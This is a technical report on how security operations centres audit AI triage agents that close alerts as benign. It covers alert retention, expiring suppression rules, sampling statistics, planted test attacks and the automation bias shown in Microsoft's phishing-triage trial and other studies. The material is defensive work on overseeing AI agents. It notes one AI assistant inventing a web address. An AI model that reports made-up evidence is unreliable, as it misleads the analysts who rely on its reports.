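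| Missing logs arrive | Alerts closed while those logs were incomplete | The whole gap |
| Researchers publish an attacker's address or a malicious file's fingerprint | Those that contain it | All stored records |

The 90-day limit is a judgement based on very few cases. The unseen alert at the US agency came 16 days before its SOC discovered the intruders, and Medibank's earliest alerts came 48 days before its security team acted on one. A 30-day search would have found the agency's alert but not Medibank's earliest ones. Milajerdi and colleagues cite an older estimate by the security firm Mandiant that one group's malware remained in its victims' networks for an average of 365 days, which is a reason to store closed alerts for at least a year, even if routine searches cover only 90 days.

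When the software brings closed alerts back, it should attach them to the new case as a timeline, with repeats from the same rule on one line, rather than return them all to the queue. The analyst can then reopen the few that matter. A SOC with 4,500 alerts a day accumulates 405,000 in 90 days. If these are spread evenly across 3,000 accounts and machines, each has 135, and reviewing those at ten minutes per alert would take more than 22 hours.

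The timeline should show the evidence behind each closure as well as the verdict. If it shows only the word "benign", an agent may treat an earlier mistaken closure as a reason to close the new alert too. Notes explaining a closure may also be hard to find. According to Microsoft's documentation, when Defender merges two incidents, comments and activity entries from the abandoned incident do not move to the combined one.

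### When suppression rules should expire

A suppression rule can defeat all these measures, because a suppressed alert may leave no record to combine or reopen. Ndichu and colleagues note that overloaded analysts resort to blanket suppression, which creates blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit.

Narrow exceptions still help. Canale's software learned which rules fired on which people and machines during normal activity, and suppressed those combinations. This cut false alarms from 30 to 11 a day, while the share of attacks found within the budget of ten rose from 49% to 63%. But the software learned the exceptions in 12 hours and kept them for the rest of each test. In a real company, it could have learned an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder was already active during those hours.

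Each exception should therefore have an owner, a stated reason and an end date that follows from the reason. An exception for a travelling employee ends when she returns, and one for a server repair ends with the approved maintenance period. An approved scanner may need an exception indefinitely, but the exception's owner should renew it every 90 days after checking a sample of the activity it hid. Any exception should end early if the machine changes purpose, the account passes to someone else, or an analyst confirms an attack involving either. While an exception is in force, the detection tool should keep recording the matches it suppresses so that later searches can find them.

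Suppose an analyst had responded to the first alert in the invented intrusion by creating an exception with no end date for the accounts manager's foreign sign-ins. The SOC might later discover the intruder, reset her password and remove his phone from her account. If he then stole the new password and signed in from abroad again, the exception would hide that alert too.

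## Estimating missed attacks by sampling and planted tests

A SOC that keeps its closed alerts can have analysts re-examine a sample and count the mistakes. Because attacks are rare, finding no mistakes even in a large sample is only weak evidence that no attacks were missed. Analysts learn more per hour of work by planting test attacks, which are harmless imitations of real ones. They can also find some real missed attacks by checking old closures against later information.

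### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction q of an agent's closures are wrong and analysts review n of them at random. The chance that all n are correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. If all n are correct, the largest plausible q is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so this upper limit is about 3 ÷ n.

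Under the rule of three, a SOC that finds no missed attacks in n reviews can be 95% confident that the true rate of missed attacks is below about 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples above 30, to caution them against reading too much into a complication rate of zero.

Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts a week, and analysts review 300 of them and find no attacks. The rate of wrong closures is then below about 1%, but that could still mean up to about 100 that week. If 1 alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, an agent that closed all 10,000 unread would make only one wrong closure, and analysts reviewing 300 alerts would miss it 97% of the time.

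Verifying the cost rule's limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reviews that find no missed attacks, or three full weeks of closures. At ten minutes per review, that is 125 forty-hour weeks of work for one analyst. Smaller samples from many weeks can add up to 30,000, but only if the agent's model, instructions and mix of alerts stay much the same throughout.

Analysts can learn even less about the miss rate from a clean sample. If they confirmed four escalated attack alerts in the same week, the agent may have closed between zero and 100 other attack alerts, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 96%.

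### Reviewers who overlook attacks

The rule of three holds only if reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only a share s, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). With reviewers who catch 80% of attacks, 300 reviews that find no attacks put the limit at 125 wrong closures in 10,000 instead of 100.

Reviewers in other fields have done much worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a study in which people checking documents for lawsuits missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant ones. If a security reviewer missed 75% of attacks, the limit would rise to 400.

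A SOC can estimate s, the share of attacks its reviewers recognise, by mixing known attack alerts into their work without telling them which ones they are. If they recognise 16 of 20, the best estimate of s is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. A cautious auditor would use 56%, which means there could be about 180 wrong closures. The known alerts should include some that the agent closed, because attacks the agent missed may also be harder for people to spot.

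Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first judge each item with the software's verdict hidden, so that it cannot sway them. Where a reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer then sees the verdict and may change their judgment, but all changes are logged. In a SOC, a senior analyst should settle the remaining disagreements, since one reviewer's mistaken "attack" could otherwise inflate the estimate of missed attacks by dozens.

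### Acceptance sampling in security companies

Factories often inspect a few items from each batch and reject the batch if too many are defective. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how Expel, which runs a SOC for other companies, applies ISO 2859-1, an international standard for this method. In the paper's example, which uses some made-up numbers, an inspector checks 20 of about 500 daily alerts, and the day's work fails if the inspector finds more than four defects.

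Expel uses check sheets to assess whether analysts followed the right process. For example, the inspections found that analysts investigated activity in Amazon's cloud in different ways, so Expel automated that work. But the same limits would be a very weak test for missed attacks, because a day on which one alert in five was defective would pass about 63% of the time.

Wirespeed, which automates security operations, uses a stricter limit. Reynolds writes in *AQL* that a single missed escalation in a random sample fails the whole batch, and people then review every case from that period. The protection this gives depends on the sample size. If 5 of 10,000 closures are wrong and staff sample 200, they have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five. If the batch fails, reviewing all 10,000 closures would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes per case.

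Some companies sample a fixed percentage instead. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that analysts at the vendor Intezer check a random 5% of all alerts its system processes. At that rate, 10,000 closures would get about 500 reviews. If those reviews found no wrong closures, the upper limit would be 60 wrong closures, or 0.6%. A smaller SOC with 1,000 closures would do only 50 reviews, and the same result would give a limit of about 6%, because precision depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the percentage sampled.

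### What lawyers learned from discarded documents

Lawyers in a lawsuit may have to find the relevant documents among millions. They often use software to predict which documents are relevant, and set the rest aside. Reviewers then check a sample of the documents set aside to estimate elusion, the share that is actually relevant. The equivalent for security alerts is the share of an agent's closures that are wrong.

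e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes using elusion as a pass-or-fail test. The legal team chooses the highest rate it will accept, calculates the sample size, and passes the discarded set only if the sample contains no relevant documents. This is the rule of three in reverse, and the article acknowledges that a clean sample does not prove that nothing was missed.

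A review can have a low elusion rate and still miss much of the relevant material. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software maker Relativity, give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. The software discards 491,500 of them. Reviewers check 1,500 of the discards and find 10 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 0.67%. That implies about 3,290 relevant documents among all the discards, so the review found only 67% of the relevant material. Even with 1,500 documents checked, the confidence interval for the 67% estimate runs from 41% to 83%.

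Fixed sample sizes can also create false confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the legal field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Two percentage points of 10,000 closed alerts is 200 alerts, far more than the likely number of attacks. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that sellers and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can measure the share of relevant documents found.

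An estimate based on only a few missed items is imprecise. The law firm Sidley describes a dispute in which one side found two relevant documents in a sample of almost 2,400. That rate suggested that about 530 relevant documents remained among the roughly 660,000 discarded, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70 to 2,000.

Sampling only the discarded documents can miss errors made elsewhere in the review. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives an invented case in which software leaves 4 million documents unread and people read another million. A sample of the unread documents suggests that the review found 76% of the relevant ones. Samples of the documents people read show that the readers wrongly rejected about 300,000 relevant ones, which lowers the estimate to 37%.

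A real comparison by the law firm Redgrave produced a similar gap. A review was estimated to have found 100% of the relevant documents based on a sample of what the software had discarded, but only 64% based on a blind sample of the whole collection. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, explains that the 64% was the result for a 24-person team using an older kind of machine learning. A generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection.

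A SOC can undercount missed attacks if it audits only its agent's closures. Suppression rules may have hidden other attack alerts, and analysts may have wrongly closed alerts that the agent escalated. To estimate all the attacks the SOC missed, auditors should also sample suppressed alerts and analysts' closures, and keep those results separate from the agent's.

### Sampling where misses are likely

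Most alerts in a simple random sample are routine. In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the closed alerts into groups and check a larger share of the groups where mistakes are more likely or would do more harm. For most legal reviews, Ahmadia and colleagues consider a simple random sample sufficient unless there is reason to think the groups differ. A SOC has such a reason, because Tsegai and colleagues found that their agents dismissed far more attack alerts when searches returned no records.

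The table uses invented figures for ten weeks, with 10,000 closures and 72 reviews a week. An alert that fits several groups goes into the first of them. The fixed limits should have sent most alerts about critical assets to an analyst, so the critical-asset group mainly contains alerts about accounts and machines linked to those assets, plus any that got through because the asset list was outdated.

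| Group | Alerts closed | Alerts reviewed | Closures represented by each review | Attack alerts found | Estimated wrong closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical assets and anything directly linked to them | 2,000 | 160 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign confidence just above the threshold | 6,000 | 160 | 37.5 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Rules that rarely fire | 2,000 | 120 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Few or no records retrieved | 10,000 | 120 | 83.3 | 1 | 83.3 |
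| All other closures | 80,000 | 160 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 720 | | 2 | About 121 |

To estimate the total number of wrong closures, auditors multiply the number of attack alerts found in each group by the number of closures each review represents. The estimate here is 121 wrong closures, or 0.12% of closures. Dividing the two attack alerts found by the 720 reviews done would give 0.28%, more than twice as high, because the auditors deliberately reviewed a larger share of the risky alerts.

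The estimate of 121 is very uncertain. The 160 reviews in the last group found no attacks, but by the rule of three that group could still contain 1,500 wrong closures. Adding such limits from several groups would overstate the number of wrong closures, since the groups are unlikely to all be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits compounds their overestimates.

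Stratified sampling is therefore a poor way to set an upper bound on the overall error rate here. If reviewers checked a simple random sample of 720 closures and found no errors, the upper bound would be about 420 wrong closures in total. Stratified sampling does offer a better chance of finding a miss. If the agent wrongly closed ten attack alerts in the ten weeks, two in each group, the stratified sample would have about a 31% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 7% for the simple random sample.

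The last group still needs some reviews, because otherwise auditors would never discover the agent's mistakes on alerts that everybody considered routine.

### How to plant a test attack

The SOC can plant an attack to get an attack alert whenever it needs one, instead of searching thousands of closed alerts for a real one. A tester might sign in to an employee's account from a foreign address, with the employee's permission, and then register a new phone. Doing this on live systems tests the detection rules as well as the agent. Feeding the agent a copied alert takes less work but cannot reveal attacks that raise no alert.

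Before each test, the tester writes down the accounts, machines, times and expected alerts, and stores the plan where neither the agent nor the analysts on duty can find it. A calendar entry labeled "security test" would give the agent a legitimate reason to close the alert. For the same reason, testers should vary the accounts and network addresses they use. A manager outside the shift needs to know about the test and be able to stop analysts from shutting down a server because of it.

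The tests should cover all stages of an intrusion, from the first sign-in to data theft. Some should consist of a single step, because a real intruder may raise only one alert. Others should run over several days to test whether the SOC still connects a closed alert with later ones. A few should include a believable cover story, such as a repair ticket number in a field that the tester controls.

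After the test, the tester removes any phones, accounts or files it left behind. Someone must also label the alerts as planted attacks. If the alerts stay labelled as harmless, the agent may later use them as examples of correct closures.

The table scores one imaginary week of tests.

| Planted attack | Alerts raised | Alerts the agent closed | First alert to reach an analyst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
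| Foreign sign-in, then a new phone | 2 | 1 | The second, after six hours | Caught late |
| Remote administration tool on a file server | 1 | 1 | None | Lost case |
| Scan of the internal network | 3 | 0 | The first | Caught |
| Large transfer to outside storage | 1 | 0 | The first | Caught, but after the data left |
| Mailbox rule forwarding messages outside | 0 | 0 | None | Not detected |

The agent missed 2 of 7 alerts, or 29%. Counted by case, it missed 1 of the 4 attacks that raised an alert, or 25%. The SOC as a whole missed 2 of 5 attacks, but one of those raised no alert, so catching it requires a new detection rule rather than a better agent. None of these rates reflects the six-hour delay in the first test, so the SOC should report delays separately.

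### What 59 planted attacks can prove

The rule of three works much better on planted attacks because every test involves an attack. Catching 59 independent attacks without a miss is therefore enough to put the miss rate on those types below about 5%, because an agent that missed 5% would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹).

The SOC should fix the number of tests in advance, because testers who keep adding tests until the results look good will approve some bad agents by luck. Supporting the same 5% limit takes 93 tests in total if the agent misses one, and 124 if it misses two.

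The 5% applies to the whole mix of tests. If the 59 are spread over five types of attack, each type has only about 12 tests, and even if the agent catches all 12, its miss rate for that type could still be as high as 22%. Repeating one script 59 times gives much less evidence than running 59 different tests, since an agent that recognises the script once will probably recognise it again.

Planted tests can also help estimate how many real attacks the agent lost. Suppose that in 12 weeks it lost 12 of 60 planted attacks that raised alerts, or 20%, while eight real attacks reached analysts. If the agent also lost 20% of real attacks, those eight were the remaining 80%, so about ten real attacks raised alerts and the agent lost two. The confidence interval for the lost share is 11% to 32%, which gives roughly one to four lost attacks. That range doesn't allow for chance variation in the small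 number of real attacks, so the actual uncertainty is wider.

This calculation assumes that real intruders behave like the testers. Planted tests measure the miss rate only for techniques that testers know and choose to imitate. With the small model that Canale trained, a SOC that planted only familiar attacks would have underestimated the miss rate on unfamiliar types by a factor of three. People who have not seen the agent's instructions or past test results should therefore design some of the tests, although even they cannot plant a technique that only an intruder knows.

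The results also go out of date. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend considering validating again when the instructions, the model or the material under review changes substantially. A SOC can save the alerts and logs from its planted attacks and replay them whenever the agent changes. Canale ran a similar check in the simulation, comparing results on newly generated attacks with reference values, and recommends running it nightly. Replays quickly show whether an update has broken something that used to work, but if engineers have already adjusted the agent to pass them, they need new attacks to estimate its miss rate reliably.

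Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much alert filtering reduces the queue at a fixed miss rate. A SOC can use planted attacks to compare two versions of its agent this way. It adjusts each version's threshold until both miss the same share of the planted attacks, then counts how many harmless alerts each one closes.

### Checking old closures against later information

Retrospective checks look for real attacks among old closures, using information or judgements that were not available to the agent when it closed them.

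Security researchers regularly publish new threat intelligence, such as network addresses and file fingerprints that attackers have used. Software can compare these with all stored closures overnight. A matching fingerprint is usually strong evidence, but a network address may belong to a hosting company with thousands of innocent customers. Analysts checking address matches should therefore start with those from the period when the attacker was using the address. These checks miss intruders who use new addresses and files, so finding no matches is weak evidence that the agent missed nothing.

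A second AI system can re-examine every closure, so that analysts review only the cases where the two systems disagree. Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* argues that AI tools make it possible to check all work against a written standard instead of a random sample. PwC, which sells an AI agent for this purpose, says that SOCs usually sample about 10% of closed tickets. Checking every closure covers the tickets a sample leaves out, but a system that only checks whether a closure is well documented may approve a convincing explanation that is wrong.

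A separate check can catch more missed attacks, but it also flags harmless alerts. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, using the other four standard approaches to recheck the best one's closures would have caught most of its misses, but also flagged up to 14% of harmless alerts. At that rate, rechecking 10,000 closures a week could produce about 1,400 needless reviews, or more than 230 hours of work.

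A SOC can therefore review only a sample of the disagreements, chosen partly by how much harm a missed attack would do. Alerts that both systems classify as harmless should stay in the random audit, because the systems may miss the same attacks, especially if they are built on the same model.

**Completed investigations.** After confirming an attack, analysts can look up every alert it raised and count how many the agent closed. These closed alerts are real misses, so they are better evidence than imitations. But an attack that the SOC found through an escalated alert cannot be a lost case. If eight such attacks raised 30 alerts and the agent closed nine, the miss rate among those alerts is 30%, but the number of lost cases has to be zero because the sample includes only attacks found through escalated alerts.

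Attacks discovered in other ways can also reveal alerts that were wrongly closed. Target learned of its breach from the Justice Department, and other companies hear from customers or business partners. The SOC should record how it learned of each attack and count those reported by outsiders separately. It should also record each miss under the date the alert was wrongly closed, so that an old mistake doesn't count against a newer version of the agent.

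### Spending 40 hours a week

Forty hours is a tenth of a ten-person SOC's weekly working time. If analysts spent all of it on random reviews at ten minutes each, they could check 240 closures. Even if they found no errors, there could still be up to about 125 wrong closures in 10,000, and any particular one would have only a 2.4% chance of being reviewed. The plan below divides the time differently and assumes that each planted attack takes three hours to prepare, run, score and clean up. A SOC should replace that figure with its own measurements.

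| Work | Hours | Weekly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test attacks | 15 | Five attacks |
| Stratified audit | 12 | 72 closed alerts |
| Retrospective checks | 8 | 48 closed alerts: 24 disagreements with a second system, 12 intelligence matches and 12 from past incidents |
| Testing the reviewers | 2 | 12 known attack alerts mixed into the audit |
| Settling disputes and recording results | 3 | As needed |

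Planted attacks get the most time because they provide the only direct estimate of the miss rate within a few months. Planting five a week gives 60 in 12 weeks, which is just enough for the 5% limit if the agent catches them all. They also test every stage of an intrusion, whereas 72 audited closures will usually contain no attack.

The audit is still worth 12 hours because it covers live alerts that no tester thought to imitate. It can also reveal problems, such as a log that the agent has stopped searching, well before an attack is missed. Of the 72 reviews, 16 should come from the large group of routine closures, as in the stratified example.

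Retrospective checks take less analyst time because software does most of the searching. The eight hours set aside for them should be flexible. If a new fingerprint matches 30 old closures, analysts need to look at them that week, even if the audit has to wait. After the model changes, the SOC should move time from the audit to planted attacks until it has enough results for the new version.

The two hours spent testing reviewers show how reliable the audit is. If reviewers recognise only half of the known attack alerts, each review that finds no attack counts for half as much as it would if they recognised them all, and training them will improve the audit more than adding reviews.

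A smaller SOC with only ten hours a week for this work should spend about six on two planted attacks and the rest on retrospective checks. Ten hours of random review would cover only 60 closures a week, which would find an attack alert about once every three years if 1 closure in 10,000 were wrong.

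## How people review verdicts that an alert is benign

Analysts who audit closed alerts or approve a triage agent's proposed closures have to notice attacks that the agent judged harmless, and they notice fewer when they can see its verdict. The best evidence for this comes from a randomised trial of the earlier, phishing-only version of Microsoft's triage agent.

### Microsoft's trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. Each analyst classified 25 reported emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the message text, its links and safe copies of any attachments.

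- The 52 analysts in the Control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, starting with the emails it had called malicious.
- The 59 in the "Blind" group also got the emails the agent had called malicious first, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI system had sorted them.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to add errors to test how analysts would handle them. Bono gave ten malicious emails a false "non-malicious" verdict, with an explanation taken from a harmless email. For example, Bono paired a fake Microsoft 365 message with the explanation for a genuine one. Five harmless emails got a false "malicious" verdict. Each analyst's 25 emails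 included one error of each kind. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its non-malicious ones were correct.

| Email | AI verdict | Control analysts who called it malicious | Aware analysts who called it malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | False "non-malicious" | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless | Correct | 35% | 14% |
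| Harmless | False "malicious" | 48% | 54% |

Of the analysts who saw a false "non-malicious" verdict on a malicious email, 46% (about 26 of 56) missed the email, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) in the Control group. Each analyst had only one such email. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 46 percentage points.

False "malicious" verdicts had little effect, and the gap between 54% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The Aware group also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group. Bono reasonably concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them.

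The analysts in the trial reviewed every email, but the product closes those it classifies as non-malicious. Bono therefore calculated the effect of automatic closure by leaving those emails out. On that basis, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group, and about 83% of the gain came from skipping emails the agent had classified as non-malicious. The 6.5 figure assumes that all the agent's verdicts are correct and that about 12% of emails are malicious. It falls to 3.1 if 20% are malicious, the agent detects 80% of them, and 80% of its malicious verdicts are correct.

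### Two conclusions from the same numbers

Bono infers that analysts gain little by reviewing benign verdicts, because they usually agree with the agent. The review takes time that analysts could spend on emails the agent labels malicious, so Bono recommends closing the rest without human review.

Analysts in the Control group, who saw no AI verdict, caught 83% of the malicious emails that nearly half of the Aware group missed. People can evidently recognise many of the agent's mistakes, so a SOC that wants to find those mistakes should hide the verdict from its reviewers.

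The table uses the trial's figures to roughly compare three ways to handle emails that the agent calls non-malicious. It assumes that the agent misses one malicious email in five and that analysts see the agent's verdict when they review the emails it flags.

| Emails the agent called non-malicious | Share of all malicious emails caught |
|---|---|
| Closed unseen | 70% |
| Reviewed with the verdict shown | 81% |
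| Reviewed with the verdict hidden | 87% |

For example, the last row is 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 83%. The figures are approximate because no group worked exactly this way, and the same method gives 82% for the Control group instead of the published 79%. Still, even analysts who could see the verdict caught more than half of the agent's misses, a larger benefit than Bono's conclusion suggests.

Bono compares the 70% with the Control group's 79%. After adjustment for experience, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.497), which Bono reads as no loss of protection. But a non-significant difference does not establish that the methods are equally good, and this p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 15 points worse than manual review to about 8 points better. The trial was too small to answer Bono's original question of whether the catch rate would stay within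 about 3 points of manual review.

Seeing the verdict also reduced the share of harmless emails that analysts wrongly called malicious, from 35% to 14%. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before raising an alarm. The usual measure of how well they tell them apart is d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless items flagged), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the emails with a non-malicious verdict, d′ is about 1.3 for the Control group and 1.2 for the Aware group. Analysts who saw the verdict were about as good as the Control group at telling the emails apart, but wanted much stronger evidence before calling one malicious.

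Their caution made sense under the trial's rules. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they recognised and one for each harmless email, and faster work also raised their pay. On points alone, they should have called an email malicious only if the chance that it was exceeded one in five. Bono had told the Aware group that about one in 20 non-malicious verdicts was wrong.

A SOC has much more to lose from a missed attack than from a false alarm. In the trial, hiding the verdict led to 21 more false alarms per 100 harmless emails and 29 more catches per 100 malicious emails wrongly labelled harmless. If a false alarm costs $20 and a missed attack costs $200,000, as in the earlier examples, the extra false alarms cost $420 per 100 harmless emails, and the extra catches save $5.8 million per 100 mislabelled malicious ones. By that calculation, analysts reviewing alerts judged benign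 should not see the verdict if more than about 1 in 14,000 of those verdicts is wrong.

But few SOCs could review every benign verdict this way. Control analysts took about 2.4 minutes per harmless email. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but the totals for 25 emails only make sense in minutes.) If 1 in 10,000 benign verdicts were wrong, analysts working at that speed and catching 83% of attacks would spend about 480 hours for each attack they found. Because analyst time is short, Bono's recommendation to close most of these emails unseen is sensible if the agent has passed its tests. The shortage of time is not a reason to show the verdict to people who audit a sample.

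### How far the trial applies to other alerts

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. All the emails came from one company, and only ten malicious emails were labelled benign. The agent had classified all ten as malicious before Bono changed the verdicts. Emails that the agent misclassifies on its own may also be harder for people to recognise. If so, reviewers would miss more than 17% of them even with the verdict hidden.

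The Control and Aware groups also differed in the order of their emails, not only in the verdicts. Aware analysts reviewed all the flagged emails first, then the 20 that the agent had called non-malicious, which included the wrongly labelled one. This order may have made them less alert. The Blind group's miss rate could help separate the effects of order and verdict, but Bono does not report it.

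### Automation bias and rare attacks

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises earlier research, including a 2012 review that found clinicians deferred to incorrect automated advice. Other work attributes complacency partly to people paying less attention to a task when a machine handles it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, explicitly mentions automation bias.

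People are also more likely to miss an attack when attacks are rare, and hiding the verdict does not solve this. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated office job in which they handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, which is steepest where attacks are rarest.

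Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for the way people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. A triage agent that works well therefore makes its work harder for people to check. In Microsoft's trial, one email in five was malicious. An analyst who audits closures may see one attack in 10,000 alerts, so their miss rate is probably higher than the Control group's 17%.

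### What happens in working SOCs

Thurner and colleagues interviewed SOC staff between January 2025 and April 2026. The staff expected review to weaken over time, and they rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. One manager said people start skipping the review because the tool has worked so far, and keep skipping it until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted they did not always check a model's output.

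In interviews, practitioners attributed over-reliance on AI to time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI system is involved in the decision. Many wanted the model to explain its verdicts, but one engineer warned that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Some proposed having two people approve important decisions. These interviews record what practitioners believe and remember, so they can't measure how often over-reliance leads to a missed attack.

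*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI assistant in a university's SOC, is more reassuring. The assistant, called the Companion, investigates an alert and drafts the closing report but cannot close the alert itself. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They reused at least part of the draft text on 98 tickets but changed the verdict on 36. Banstola and colleagues say this seems to ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much.

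The direction of the changes makes that conclusion doubtful. The published counts imply the following table.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 36 changes, 34 made the verdict less serious, so the analysts were willing to overrule the Companion when it suggested more work. None of them overruled any of its 38 benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody checked the tickets independently, so the study cannot show whether these analysts would have caught a wrong one.

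Analysts' local knowledge often gave them good reason to close uncertain tickets as benign. Of the 26 they closed this way, 15 concerned Cloudflare's tunnelling service, which makes a private computer reachable from outside. Students at the university commonly run such tunnels. Intruders use them too, so a particular tunnel isn't necessarily harmless just because most are. An audit should check whether the analyst looked at who was running the tunnel. Analysts also deleted the Companion's stated doubts from the final report on 26 tickets, so anyone who later read only the report would not know about them.

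Analysts caught some errors. On one ticket, the Companion made up a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from. But analysts rarely asked such questions, and on 91 of the 108 tickets they sent no further messages after starting the investigation.

The analysts used the Companion much more after it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. A screenshot lets an analyst confirm what a search returned without repeating the search. But it cannot show that the Companion searched for the wrong thing or left out an important log, both common reasons for wrong closures.

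The results also depend on which tickets the analysts chose to give the Companion. Use was voluntary, and the researchers offered it only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, to reduce the chance that they would overlook its mistakes. The SOC had not officially approved the Companion, so analysts used it at their own risk. Analysts might be less cautious in a SOC that required everyone to use such a tool.

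### When AI help made analysts more accurate

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts investigate alerts better with AI. The alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people to work with or without an investigation agent from the vendor Dropzone AI. Each person handled two simulated alerts, one about access to an Amazon storage bucket and one about failed sign-ins to Microsoft's identity service.

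According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of the AI-assisted group correctly decided whether the storage alert needed further action, compared with 68% of those working manually. For the sign-in alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The AI-assisted group was 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the sign-in alert.

These large gains are consistent with Microsoft's trial, where analysts also did better with the agent when its verdicts were correct. When the agent made no errors and the emails it called non-malicious were closed automatically, analysts caught 88% of malicious emails, compared with 79% without AI. People can do better with AI on average and still miss more of the attacks that the AI gets wrong.

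The Dropzone study did not test that second possibility. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes its scope as escalated alerts where people must "validate a malicious finding". The published descriptions don't mention planting false AI verdicts to see whether analysts would catch them. The study used only two alerts, and the agent had closed neither, so it is good evidence for giving analysts AI help with escalated alerts but almost no evidence about how they review benign verdicts. Dropzone is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project, though Cloud Security Alliance (2025) states that the company had no influence on the content.

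### A design for reviewing benign verdicts

If an audit contains only closed alerts, the reviewers know that the agent judged every one of them harmless. To hide the verdict, the SOC should mix in alerts that the agent escalated. These can come from the live queue, where someone would have to review them anyway. The review screen should show the alerts in random order and hide the agent's confidence, explanation, labels and closure status.

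Reviewers still need the records that the agent retrieved, and they should be able to run their own searches in case it looked in the wrong place. The same arrangement suits alerts that always go to an analyst, such as those about new administrator accounts. The agent can collect the records in advance but should not show its opinion until the analyst has filed a verdict. This saves less time than giving the analyst a finished report, but it keeps the analyst's verdict independent of the agent's.

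Reviewers can see the agent's reasoning after they file a verdict. Reading it may alert them to a fact they missed, but it may also lead them to abandon a correct answer. Suppose a reviewer flags 16 of 20 known attacks before seeing the agent's verdict, then withdraws five flags after reading its explanations. If only final verdicts counted, the audit would catch 11 attacks instead of 16. A senior analyst should therefore examine every alert that a reviewer initially flagged, even if the reviewer later withdrew the flag.

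Planting known attacks among the alerts stops attacks from becoming so rare that reviewers no longer expect them, and lets the team measure how many reviewers recognise. The 40-hour weekly plan has 12 known attack alerts for every 72 closed ones. With another 12 escalated alerts mixed in, one alert in eight would be a known attack, which is between the 5% and 20% rates in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment. The number of known attacks should vary from session to session, because reviewers who expect exactly two may relax after finding them.

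The SOC should give some planted attacks a wrong benign verdict and a believable explanation, using Bono's method for making false verdicts. It can then count how often reviewers change a correct answer when they see the explanation. It should tell reviewers in advance that the audit contains planted attacks, and correct the record afterwards so that nobody starts responding to a planted attack.

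Planting more attacks will probably also lead reviewers to flag more harmless alerts. If they flagged harmless alerts as often as Bono's Control group did, they would flag about 25 of 72 closed alerts a week. Settling these at ten minutes each would take the senior analyst more than four hours, but the weekly plan allows three. Reviewers who can run their own searches may flag fewer harmless alerts.

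The share of planted attacks that reviewers catch in the audit is probably higher than the share of attacks they would catch in the ordinary queue, where attacks are much rarer.

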